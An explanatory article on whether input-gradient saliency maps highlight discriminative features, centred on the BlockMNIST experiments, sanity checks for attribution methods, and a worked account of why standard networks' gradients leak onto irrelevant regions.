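# Do input-gradient saliency maps highlight discriminative features? BlockMNIST and related tests

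## What is an input-gradient saliency map, and what is it assumed to show?

An input-gradient saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how fast a classifier's output changes when that pixel changes. Researchers and engineers commonly assume that the prediction depends on the bright pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* using BlockMNIST, a dataset in which every image has a handwritten digit, which determines the label, above or below a patch that is irrelevant to the label. Their networks classified almost every image correctly, but the maps of the ordinarily trained ones highlighted the patch as well as the digit.

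### Scores, gradients and maps

An image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, from an image's pixel values. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one logit with respect to every pixel, evaluated at a particular image. If a pixel's derivative is 3, raising that pixel by a tiny amount t raises the logit by about 3t. A basic saliency map shows the absolute value of this derivative at each pixel. Some researchers differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, instead of the logit.

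This form of the map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who credit an earlier group with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. They use backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation also used in training, to compute the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to the pixels. Then they take absolute values and, for a colour image, keep the largest channel value at each pixel. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only one backward pass and no annotation beyond the image labels.

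### A classifier with three pixels

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the map with a linear classifier, and a very small one is enough to follow the argument. Suppose a classifier separates "seven" from "one" using three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It gives "seven" the logit

f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0x₃

and gives "one" the logit −f(x). Image A is (1, 0, 1), so "seven" gets a logit of 3 and wins. Image B is (0, 1, 0), so "seven" gets −1, "one" gets 1, and "one" wins.

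The gradient of f is its weight vector, (3, −1, 0), at A, B and every other image. The saliency map is therefore always (3, 1, 0), for either class, and depends only on the classifier. For image B, the map is brightest at the first pixel, even though that pixel is black in the image.

For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues approximate the logit with its first-order Taylor expansion around the image, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. The map then shows the weights of a linear classifier that approximates the network near the image. The approximation may not hold for large changes, such as deleting a pixel.

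The stand-in can differ from image to image because of how most image networks work. Their basic unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given image some units are on and the rest are off. As long as no unit switches, the network is exactly linear. A different image switches on different units and so has a different gradient. Take

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

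At image A, only the first unit is on and the gradient is (3, 0, 0). At image B, only the second unit is on and the gradient is (0, 2, 0). Unlike a linear classifier, a ReLU network can therefore give different images different maps, though training may not find weights that do this.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the softmax probabilities. For example, adding 5x₃ to both logits of the linear classifier above leaves its predictions unchanged, but the map becomes (3, 1, 5), which is brightest at a pixel that has no effect on the probabilities. The gradient of the loss does not change. Shah and colleagues repeated their experiments with loss gradients and report that the results held, so this problem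 with logit gradients does not explain the BlockMNIST puzzle.

### Assumption (A) and three questions

The common reading of these maps relies on what Shah and colleagues call assumption (A): "Coordinates with larger input gradient magnitude are more relevant for model prediction compared ..." Coordinates here are pixel values. The assumption concerns how pixels rank within one image and does not specify their exact scores.

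Their abstract words the assumption slightly differently, saying that gradient magnitudes noisily highlight "discriminative task-relevant features". A discriminative feature is a part of the given image that carries information about its label. This depends on the individual image, so if the top half of an image holds the patch, that half is not discriminative there, even though the top half of other images may hold a digit. The two wordings agree when a model uses the informative parts of an image and nothing else. They differ when, for example, a network recognises cats by their ears alone, because the tail also carries information about the label but plays no part in the prediction.

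So a person reading a map may want to answer any of three questions, and for the linear classifier on image B, the answer to each is a different pixel.

- *What change would alter the output?* Pixel one. Brightening it lowers the logit of "one" three times as fast as darkening pixel two by the same amount. The gradient measures precisely this, for very small changes and with all other pixels held fixed.
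- *What in this image produced the output?* Pixel two, if the comparison is with an all-black image, since the whole logit of 1 comes from it. Against an all-white image the answer flips. The logit of "one" is then −2 for the reference and 1 for image B, and the darkness of pixel one accounts for the entire difference.
- *What in this image carries information about the label?* The weights cannot settle this, because it is a fact about the data. Suppose pixel three is white in every "seven" in the dataset and black in every "one", while the other two pixels follow the label only loosely. Pixel three is then the most discriminative, and the classifier makes no use of it.

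The founding paper does not distinguish between these claims. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank pixels by "their influence on the score", then explain that the derivative shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and conclude that the map highlights areas "discriminative with respect to the given class". They used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than image labels. This is a respectable result for a method with no location data, and it suggests that bright pixels tend to lie on the object. But a colour-segmentation step expanded the bright spots into full outlines, and a pixel can lie on the object without the prediction depending on it.

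### Other attribution methods

An attribution method scores or ranks input pixels by their supposed importance to one prediction. Researchers have developed several alternatives to the plain gradient, either to reduce its visual noise or because it vanishes where the output has levelled off.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. A black pixel scores zero, so on image B the method singles out pixel two. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, usually black, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. The scores add up to the difference between the model's two outputs. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

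Other methods alter the backward pass or stop it early. Guided Backprop sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In a ReLU network without bias terms, one common variant of LRP equals gradient times input. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which makes a coarse heat map. Occlusion uses no gradient. It blanks a patch of the image and records how much the output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

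These methods often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients or the conservation rule in LRP, and state that there "is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". The three-pixel example above illustrates this with its two reference images.

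### Standard and robust models

The BlockMNIST result turns on how the network learned. A standard model is a network trained on unmodified images in the usual way. A robust model comes from adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst small alteration of each training image:

minimise over the weights the average of max‖δ‖≤ε loss(x + δ, y).

Here x is the image, y its label and δ the alteration. The perturbation budget ε caps either the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ₂ version) or the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞). Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes δ in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. Shah and colleagues used eight such steps of size ε/4 before each update of the weights.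 Their robust networks withstood perturbations far better than standard ones but were less accurate on clean images.

### Why plain gradients seemed the safest choice

Before 2021, there was a decent argument for preferring the plain gradient to methods that produce better-looking maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a convincing map need not depend on the classifier. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looks strikingly like that of several popular methods. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks.

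The model-randomisation check replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either in a cascade from the output layer downwards or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. The label-randomisation check trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. It then compared that network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps barely change in either check, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned.

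Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, failed the test because their maps stayed almost the same while Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, was randomised in 17 stages. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains whatever the weights are because both methods multiply by the image itself.

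Shah and colleagues say they study plain gradients because of this record and because many methods build on them. They also note a contrary result from a 2019 test that removed pixels and retrained the network, where gradient rankings did no better than random ones.

Later work has considerably weakened the case for these checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that whether a method passes depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both yield a map of the digit, and the similarity proves little about the method. They built tasks in which the right map differs from what an untrained network would give. In one, each image joined two small photographs in random positions, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the espresso's group determined the label. Guided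 Backprop now passed, as did the plain gradient, and both methods' maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. The plain-gradient result is in tension with BlockMNIST, where the arrangement is similar but the maps highlight both halves. However, the evidence for it consists of example images, and the network's test accuracy was only about 77%.

The more damaging criticism is that the checks' scoring favors noisy maps. The checks often compare two maps using the structural similarity index, which has the maps' covariance as a factor. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. The checks count low similarity as success, so maps of pure noise score very well. The gradients of ReLU networks are statistically similar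 to noise, which may by itself explain some of their success in the checks.

Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth stretch of lake, the lake cannot affect the output whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. When they instead blurred patches of the image in order of their scores and tracked the output, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient. This nearly reverses the 2018 ranking. Blurring is also flawed, because it produces images unlike any in the training data, but the conflict is enough to rule out using the randomisation checks to rank methods.

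Passing the sanity checks is also fairly easy. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and LRP pass with one modification, which compares the gradients of all the logits and zeroes out pixels based on the comparison. A method can also pass even if its map keeps some structure under randomisation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad among the methods that pass, although randomisation turns its map into a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the plain gradient also picks out edges in a network with a single convolutional layer. They explained that the gradient at a pixel in such a network depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are on. That pattern is constant across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up with any filter, trained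 or random.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes new attribution methods, still runs the check, but only as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and with a reference to its shortcomings. The textbook treats passing the check as a necessary condition, which seems right. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot test assumption (A), because it compares maps with each other and not with a known right answer. For example, the three-pixel linear classifier's map is its weight vector, so the map changes with the weights and passes the model-randomisation check perfectly, yet it still ranks a black pixel first on image B.

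## How does BlockMNIST arrange signal and null regions, and what do the maps show on it?

A proper test of assumption (A) needs images whose correct map is known in advance. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels a network relies on, so an odd-looking map might mean that the method is poor or that the network relies on unexpected pixels. Shah and colleagues designed BlockMNIST to remove this ambiguity. Half of every image determines the label and the other half is irrelevant to it, so the test is whether the map is brighter on the half that matters.

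### Building the images

A BlockMNIST image is 56 pixels high and 28 wide, and consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale digit images, and its digit is the label. The null block contains a square with both diagonals drawn in. It is the same for both classes, so it gives no clue to the label. A fair coin toss decides which block goes on top.

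Rebuilding BlockMNIST requires a little guesswork, because the paper shows the null patch in a picture but doesn't give the coordinates or thickness of its lines. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli have made their code public, but the README in one version of the repository describes notebooks only for ordinary photographs and a simpler synthetic dataset.

The design imitates two properties of real photographs. First, an object's position varies, so a dog may be on the left of one picture and on the right of the next. The coin toss reproduces this variation. Second, backgrounds share edges and other simple patterns with objects, and a single edge rarely reveals what the object is. The null block contains lines for this reason. A short vertical stroke could belong to a 1 or to the side of the square, and a network has to combine several strokes to tell which.

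BlockMNIST imitates photographs only in part. Its digit appears in one of two positions, always with the same background. In photographs, the background also tends to carry some information about the label, as grass does for cows. BlockMNIST excludes this on purpose, because a map that highlighted even a slightly informative background could be correct.

### The networks and what they rely on

Shah and colleagues trained a standard and a robust version of each of two networks. One is a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every first-layer unit has a separate weight for each pixel. The other is ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

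The settings they used for ordinary images are a sensible starting point for rebuilding the BlockMNIST experiments. They trained with stochastic gradient descent in batches of 256, with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a quarter every 20 epochs. They stopped after 500 epochs, or earlier if the training loss dropped below 0.001. Their MLPs had hidden layers twice as wide as the input, which would mean 3,136 units for BlockMNIST.

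The robust networks used an ℓ₂ perturbation budget of 2 for ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP, though there is some doubt about which network had which budget. The captions in Shah and colleagues' paper consistently give these figures, but the row labels in a larger set of examples swap them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 lets the adversary turn four pixels from black to white or shift every pixel by about 0.05. A budget of 4 allows sixteen such changes or a shift of about 0.10 in every pixel.

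Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. From this, Shah and colleagues infer that the predictions rest solely on the digit. The accuracy proves that the networks use the digit, since nothing else in the image is related to the label, but a network could classify perfectly and still respond to the patch.

They therefore ran a second check, setting every pixel of the null block to zero and classifying the images again. The predictions stayed the same on almost every image, though no exact count is given. This is good evidence that the null block as a whole does not decide the prediction. But the check is coarse because it records only the predicted class, and a very confident network's logits can change a lot before its prediction does.

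### What the maps show

The standard ResNet18's and standard MLP's maps for the predicted class's logit highlight both the digit and the null patch. This holds for the four images in Shah and colleagues' main illustration and for all 40 images in a larger set. The robust networks' maps highlight the digit and leave the patch dark.

Removing the square changes almost nothing, so someone debugging a classifier with the standard maps would wrongly conclude that the network bases its decision partly on the square and needs fixing. Five other attribution methods, including occlusion, also highlighted both blocks, so switching to one of them would not have helped.

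The robust and standard networks have the same architectures and accuracy, and the test images are identical. The null block is dark in the robust networks' maps, so the task does not force it to be bright. It is bright in the standard networks' maps because of how those networks learned.

Judging by eye what counts as highlighted is subjective, so Shah and colleagues also computed a score. They rank all 1,568 pixels of an image by gradient magnitude, take the top k per cent, and calculate the share of those pixels in the null block, averaged over the test images. They use values of k from 2.5% (39 pixels) to 30% (470 pixels).

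The two blocks are the same size, so a random ranking would put half of the top pixels in the null block. A ranking that always placed the digit's block first would put none there at any k tested, because the digit's block alone has 784 pixels. For both architectures, the share of top pixels in the null block was much larger for standard networks than for robust ones. The results appear only as bar charts, without exact values. The ResNet18 chart has an axis marked up to 40%, which suggests that the standard network's share stayed below the 50% expected by chance. If so, its map still favours the digit somewhat, but fails by ranking many null patch pixels above digit pixels.

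This score is more lenient than assumption (A). It counts any pixel in the digit's block as correct, including the black margin around the digit, and ignores the order of pixels within a block. A map could therefore score zero and still rank the digit's pixels badly. The robust networks' good results show that their maps highlight the correct half of the image, but not that every brighter pixel in the map matters more than every darker one.

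### Why BlockMNIST-Top is the crucial control

More ordinary explanations would also fit the standard maps. The gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, and the noise might cover the whole image. The patch also has sharp edges, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that gradients can highlight edges even in an untrained network. In either case, the patch would be bright regardless of where the digits are.

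BlockMNIST-Top tests this by always placing the digit in the top block and the patch in the bottom one, while keeping the digits, the patch and the architectures the same. If noise or sharp edges made the maps highlight the patch on BlockMNIST, they should do so here too. Instead, the maps of the standard MLP and the standard ResNet18 highlighted the digit and not the patch, and a much smaller share of the top-ranked pixels fell in the null block than on BlockMNIST.

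This result is the reason to take the BlockMNIST maps seriously as evidence about gradients. When the digit never moves, a standard network can produce the correct map without adversarial training. The result also shows that the brightness of the patch depends on the other images in the training set, since half of all BlockMNIST images have a digit in the bottom block and no BlockMNIST-Top image does. Shah and colleagues call this error feature leakage, meaning that the map highlights places where other images have their discriminative features.

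Shah and colleagues also tested whether the poor maps of standard networks are left over from their random initial weights. On four ordinary image datasets, they compared each pixel's gradient before and after training and found correlations smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, so almost nothing of the initial gradients remains after training. BlockMNIST-Top also suggests that the initial weights are not the cause, since networks trained on it started from random weights too and ended with clean maps.

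### Other digits and more classes

Telling a 0 from a 1 is about the easiest task that MNIST offers. The centre of the image is usually dark in a 0 and bright in a 1, so a handful of pixels nearly settles the matter. A network trained on such an easy task might have unusual gradients. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 2 against 4, with 3 against 7, and with all ten digits as ten classes. Each version has its own BlockMNIST-Top control. The robust networks had these budgets:

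| Digits | Type of budget | ResNet18 | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ℓ₂ | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | ℓ₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All ten | ℓ₂ | 3 | 3 |

In every test, standard networks' maps highlighted both blocks when the digit could be in either place, but only the digit when it was always on top. Robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit in both cases. The robust networks in the 3 and 7 version had an ℓ∞ budget, so their clean maps do not depend on measuring perturbations in ℓ₂.

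The evidence for these versions is thinner than for 0 and 1. It consists of maps for 40 example images from each BlockMNIST version and 20 or 40 from each control, without the null-block score. These maps rule out the possibility that the result is peculiar to the digits 0 and 1. Because every version uses the same square patch in the same two positions, they don't test whether the result depends on that patch.

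### Should a convolutional network not ignore position?

The BlockMNIST-Top control makes sense only if a network can treat the top and bottom of the image differently. An MLP can, because it has separate weights for every pixel. This is less obvious for a convolutional network, because it applies the same filters everywhere. Textbooks often describe such networks as translation-invariant, which means that moving an object does not change the output. A perfectly translation-invariant network that learned to recognise digits at the top would recognise them equally well at the bottom, even if no training image had a digit there. The clean maps on BlockMNIST-Top would then be hard to explain.

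Shah and colleagues reply that translation invariance holds only for objects far enough from the edge of the image. The required distance depends on the size of the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect one unit in the final layer. This region is large in a ResNet, and a BlockMNIST digit is always close to the top or bottom edge.

The edge matters because a convolutional layer usually pads the image with zeros so that its filters can be applied at the border. A filter near the top edge therefore receives a row of zeros that it would not receive in the middle of the image. Later layers can combine these zeros with other patterns to form units that respond to a shape only near one edge. Shah and colleagues cite 2020 work by Osman Semih Kayhan and Jan van Gemert, who found that convolutional networks learn filters tied to absolute positions in this way.

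Shah and colleagues also tested directly whether the networks were translation-invariant. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top classified BlockMNIST-Top images with 100% accuracy. On images with the digit in the bottom block and the patch on top, their accuracy fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. A translation-invariant network would have scored about the same on both sets.

This answers the objection only for the control. A network trained on BlockMNIST itself must recognise digits in both positions, and it might do so with separate detectors for the top and the bottom or with a single detector that works in either place. The 55% figure cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it comes from networks that never had to recognise a digit at the bottom. The main finding does not depend on this, because the MLP, to which the objection does not apply, produced the same maps.

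### Does the patch give away the digit's position?

The design has a further difficulty that Shah and colleagues do not discuss. The patch carries no information about the label, but it shows where the digit is, since the digit is below when the square is on top. A network could use this, for example by ignoring its digit detectors' output for the block that holds the square. The patch would then affect the computation, and a map that highlighted it would be partly right.

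The zeroing check seems to exclude this, but a small example shows that it does not. Suppose each block has only three pixels. The stroke pixel is in the centre, where a 1 has ink. The ring pixel is where a 0 has ink. The corner pixel is outside both digits but inside the square. Written in the order (stroke, ring, corner), a 1 is (1, 0, 0), a 0 is (0, 1, 0), and the patch is (1, 0, 1), because its diagonals cross at the centre. Let the classifier compute

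f = (stroke − ring − corner) in the top block + (stroke − ring − corner) in the bottom block

and answer "1" when f is positive and "0" when it is negative.

The patch contributes 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 wherever it is. An image with a 1 therefore gets f = 1 and an image with a 0 gets f = −1, so the classifier labels every image correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero also makes its contribution 0, so f does not change. But the gradient has magnitude 1 at all six pixels, so the map highlights both blocks equally. If the digit is always on top, the classifier can work without the bottom block, and the map is dark there. This classifier matches what Shah and colleagues report for standard networks on both datasets.

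Yet the classifier does depend on part of the patch. If only the patch's corner pixel goes black, nothing cancels the stroke pixel's contribution. An image with a 0 then gets f = −1 + 1 = 0, which favors neither class. Statisticians call an input like the corner pixel a suppressor variable because it has no information about the label by itself, but a model uses it to cancel a disturbance from other inputs. The zeroing check misses this dependence because it removes both the disturbance and the pixel that cancels it.

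BlockMNIST-Top differs from BlockMNIST in two ways. Digits no longer appear in the bottom block, and the network no longer has to locate the digit or cancel the effect of a patch whose position varies. Either change could in principle explain the clean maps.

Some of Shah and colleagues' other results weaken this alternative explanation. Their robust networks reached the same accuracy with maps that are dark on the patch, so the task does not require this kind of cancellation. In their simplified dataset, no patch marks the empty places where a signal could have been, yet standard networks' gradients still cover those places, so feature leakage can occur without a position cue. No one has measured how much of the brightness on the BlockMNIST patch comes from leakage and how much from real use of the patch.

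Later work has already blurred the distinction between a fault in the map and a fault in the model. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artifacts, and treats it as a fault in the model that should be corrected by editing its weights. For Shah and colleagues, feature leakage is a fault in the map of a model that predicts from the digit alone. The zeroing check is evidence against the broad claim that standard networks need the patch, but the three-pixel example shows that they could still rely on it in a narrower way that the check would miss.

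Two experiments would help settle the matter. The first is to blank small parts of the patch, such as its corners, and record the logits as well as the winning class. A network that uses the corners for cancellation would show large shifts where the full zeroing check showed none. The second is to train on a version of BlockMNIST in which the null block is always black and the digit still moves. This removes only the patch as a cue, so if standard networks' maps still highlighted the empty block, leakage alone could explain it.

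## Why does the gradient highlight a block that holds no digit?

Shah and colleagues hypothesize that a standard network's gradient also highlights places where other images have their digit, which they call feature leakage. BlockMNIST-Top supports this, but it shows only when leakage occurs, not why training produces a leaky gradient when robust networks classify just as accurately without one.

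The most likely reason is that a standard network learns detectors that add up the evidence from every position, rather than a separate detector for each one. A sum responds equally to a change in any of its terms. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified dataset, and later work traced a similar kind of averaging through training.

### Could the bright pixels be left over from the random start?

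A less interesting explanation than leakage is that training leaves some of the random initial weights in place, because the training images produce little or no update to them. The extreme case is a pixel that is black (zero) in every image. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies, so the weights on that pixel never change, unless weight decay shrinks them. The gradient there still depends on their random initial values. If much of a standard network's map came from such weights, the bright pixels in the null block would not reflect anything the network had learned.

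Besides the lack of correlation reported earlier, Shah and colleagues found in their test of initial weights that gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before. Even if the initial gradients had survived intact, they would make up only a small part of the final map.

This is good evidence against the explanation in general, but it comes from SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Shah and colleagues did not run the comparison on BlockMNIST, which has many pixels that are always black. The comparison also pools every pixel of every image, so it could miss a few pixels where the random initial weights still affect the gradient.

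### A dataset simple enough for a proof

To find out what training favours, Shah and colleagues reduced BlockMNIST to something they could analyse exactly. An input consists of d blocks in a row, where d is even and every block is a vector of the same length. A fair coin sets the label y to +1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first d/2, receives the signal y·u\*, where u\* is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also receives a little noise:

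x = [ηg₁, ηg₂, …, y·u\* + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d]

Here j is the block with the signal, each g is a random vector of length at most 1, and η sets the noise level. Shah and colleagues call the first d/2 blocks task-relevant because each holds the signal in some images, while the last d/2 never do. In any one image, only block j is discriminative.

They compare the noise blocks to BlockMNIST's null patch, but the two match only loosely. The null patch sits where other images have their digit, so it corresponds to a task-relevant block that happens to be empty. The noise blocks are more like the bottom half of BlockMNIST-Top, which never holds a digit. In these terms, BlockMNIST has two task-relevant blocks and no noise blocks, while BlockMNIST-Top has one of each.

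The reduction makes the task much easier because the two classes are exact opposites, +u\* and −u\*, unlike a handwritten 0 and 1. A linear classifier can therefore solve the task by adding up the first d/2 blocks and checking whether the sum points along u\* or against it.

### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, or neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights r, a bias b and an output weight w. The network gives the label +1 when the following score is positive:

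f(x) = the average over all neurons of w·ReLU(r·x + b)

As the number of neurons goes to infinity, the network can be described by the share of neurons that have each setting of w, r and b. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2020 that if gradient descent converges for networks of this kind, it converges to a max-margin classifier. Among networks in which each neuron's parameter vector (w, r, b) has length 1, a max-margin classifier makes the smallest correct-class score in the data, y·f(x), as large as possible.

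By Theorem 1, if η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient at every image has the same nonzero magnitude on each of the d/2 task-relevant blocks and is zero on every noise block. This network has a single score, so its loss gradient is the score's gradient multiplied by one number, and both gradients rank the blocks identically.

The map is therefore correct for the noise blocks, but it does not distinguish the block that holds the signal from the other d/2 − 1 relevant blocks, which are empty. The noise condition is strict, since with ten blocks η must be below 0.01, while the signal has length 1.

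### A worked case with ten coordinates

The smallest useful case has d = 10, blocks of a single number, u\* = 1 and no noise. One of the first five coordinates is +1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. Shah and colleagues do not report the values for this classifier, but setting d = 10 and η = 0 in the formulas in their proof gives them.

The classifier has two kinds of neuron, each making up half the network:

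- The positive neuron has output weight 0.707, input weight 0.289 on each of coordinates 1 to 5, and bias 0.289.
- The negative neuron has output weight −0.707, input weight −0.289 on each of coordinates 1 to 5, and bias 0.289.

Both neurons have zero weight on coordinates 6 to 10. The number 0.289 is 1/√12, and the squared length of each neuron is 1/2 + 5/12 + 1/12 = 1, as the definition requires.

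For the image e₁, which has +1 in the first coordinate, the positive neuron's input is 0.289 + 0.289 = 0.577, and the negative neuron's is −0.289 + 0.289 = 0. The score is therefore ½ × 0.707 × 0.577 = 0.204. By symmetry, each of the ten possible images gets a correct-class score of 0.204.

Raising coordinate 1 of e₁, which holds the signal, by a tiny amount t raises the positive neuron's input by 0.289t and the score by about 0.102t. Raising coordinate 2, which is empty, has the same effect, while raising coordinate 6 has none. The map has five equal bars on coordinates 1 to 5 and nothing on the rest.

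The negative neuron's input at e₁ is exactly 0, where the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 and its derivative is undefined. The gradient on each of the five coordinates is 0.102 if the slope there is taken as 0, and 0.204 if it is taken as 1. The five are equal in both cases, so the choice doesn't affect the map's shape. Every noise-free image gives one of the two neurons an input of exactly 0, but with a little noise this almost never happens.

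The network behaves exactly like a linear classifier on this dataset. Let s be the sum of the first five coordinates. When s is between −1 and 1, both neurons are on and f(x) = 0.204s. Every image in the dataset, and every blend of such images, falls in this range, so the map is the same for all of them, as it is for the three-pixel classifier described at the start.

### Why averaging gives a larger margin

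A ReLU network can also have the right map on this data. For example:

f(x) = the sum over i = 1, …, 5 of ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)

At e₁, only the unit for a positive first coordinate is on, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at coordinate 1. This network also classifies every image correctly, but it does not maximize the margin because its scores are small for its size.

The averaged design does better because more of its neurons respond to each image. Separate detectors for five positions and two labels split the network into ten parts, and only one part responds to any given image. In the averaged design, half the network responds to every positive image, which is five times as many neurons. These neurons must spread their input weights over five coordinates. But the squared length of a weight vector is the sum of its squared weights, so at a fixed length each weight shrinks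 only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This leaves averaging ahead by a factor of √5 when there are no biases.

Biases widen the gap. A bias adds no more to a neuron's norm than one coordinate's weight does, but a positive bias raises the neuron's input on every image. Increasing the bias helps until it equals the input weight. Beyond that, the opposing neuron switches on and cancels the gain, so the best network has a neuron whose input is exactly at the kink in its activation function.

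The table compares four designs, all with neurons of length 1. Only the averaged pair with a bias comes from Shah and colleagues' proof, but the other three use the same definitions.

| Design | Input weight | Bias | Correct-class score | Map at e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged pair with bias | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.204 | Equal on coordinates 1 to 5 |
| Averaged pair without bias | 0.316 | 0 | 0.112 | Equal on coordinates 1 to 5 |
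| Separate detectors, positive bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.071 | Covers coordinates 1 to 5 |
| Separate detectors, negative bias | 0.632 | −0.316 | 0.022 | Coordinate 1 only |

Separate detectors are not enough to produce a correct map. With a positive bias, the detectors for the four empty coordinates stay on and contribute to the gradient. They turn off only when the bias is negative, and the score is then always below 0.05, less than a quarter of the averaged pair's score.

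The advantage of averaging grows with the number of places where the signal can appear. With two places, as in BlockMNIST, the averaged pair scores 0.289, while separate detectors with a correct map score less than 0.125. BlockMNIST-Top has only one place, so there is nothing to average over and the max-margin classifier has the correct map. The theorem therefore reproduces the difference between the two datasets.

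### How the proof rules out other networks

The comparison above covers only four designs, and the proof has to cover every possible network. Shah and colleagues use a criterion from Chizat and Bach. A classifier is max-margin if somebody can assign weights to the images so that two conditions hold:

- The weights fall only on images with the lowest correct-class score.
- No neuron of length 1 has a higher weighted average score than the neurons already in the classifier.

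They give equal weight to d images, one for each combination of signal position and label, in which the noise opposes the label as strongly as possible. This noise reduces the total signal in the relevant blocks from 1 to 1 − ηd/2, the lowest possible value, so the first condition holds.

The argument for the second condition starts with an arbitrary neuron and improves it step by step. We can assume the neuron's output weight is positive, because the negative case mirrors it.

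1. Remove its weights on the noise blocks, and any part of its weights on the relevant blocks that does not point along u\*. The neuron becomes shorter and its average score does not change, so scaling it back up to length 1 raises the score.
2. If its weight on some relevant block points against u\*, reverse it. The score rises.
3. Replace its largest and smallest block weights with their mean. The neuron becomes shorter, because two equal numbers have a smaller sum of squares than two unequal numbers with the same total. The average score does not fall, because a block's weight has diminishing returns. Without noise, each unit of weight up to the size of the bias adds twice as much as a unit beyond it.
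4. When all the block weights are equal, only the output weight, the common block weight and the bias remain to be chosen. Ordinary calculus gives their best values, and a negative bias does worse.

Step 3 produces the leakage. Any neuron that favours one position over another can become better by treating them alike.

The theorem guarantees only that one such max-margin classifier exists, so others could have cleaner maps. But in the noise-free case with ten coordinates, steps 1 to 3 always give a strict improvement once the neuron is rescaled to length 1, so the two-neuron network is the only max-margin classifier.

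### Trained networks on the same data

Shah and colleagues also trained models on the ten-coordinate data, and all of them reached 100% test accuracy. A linear model's gradient is necessarily the same for every image, and here it was zero on the five noise coordinates. The gradient of a standard ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons can vary between images, but it also gave equal weight to all five relevant coordinates. After adversarial training, the same architecture highlighted only the signal coordinate, so the standard network's failure to do this was not due to a lack of capacity.

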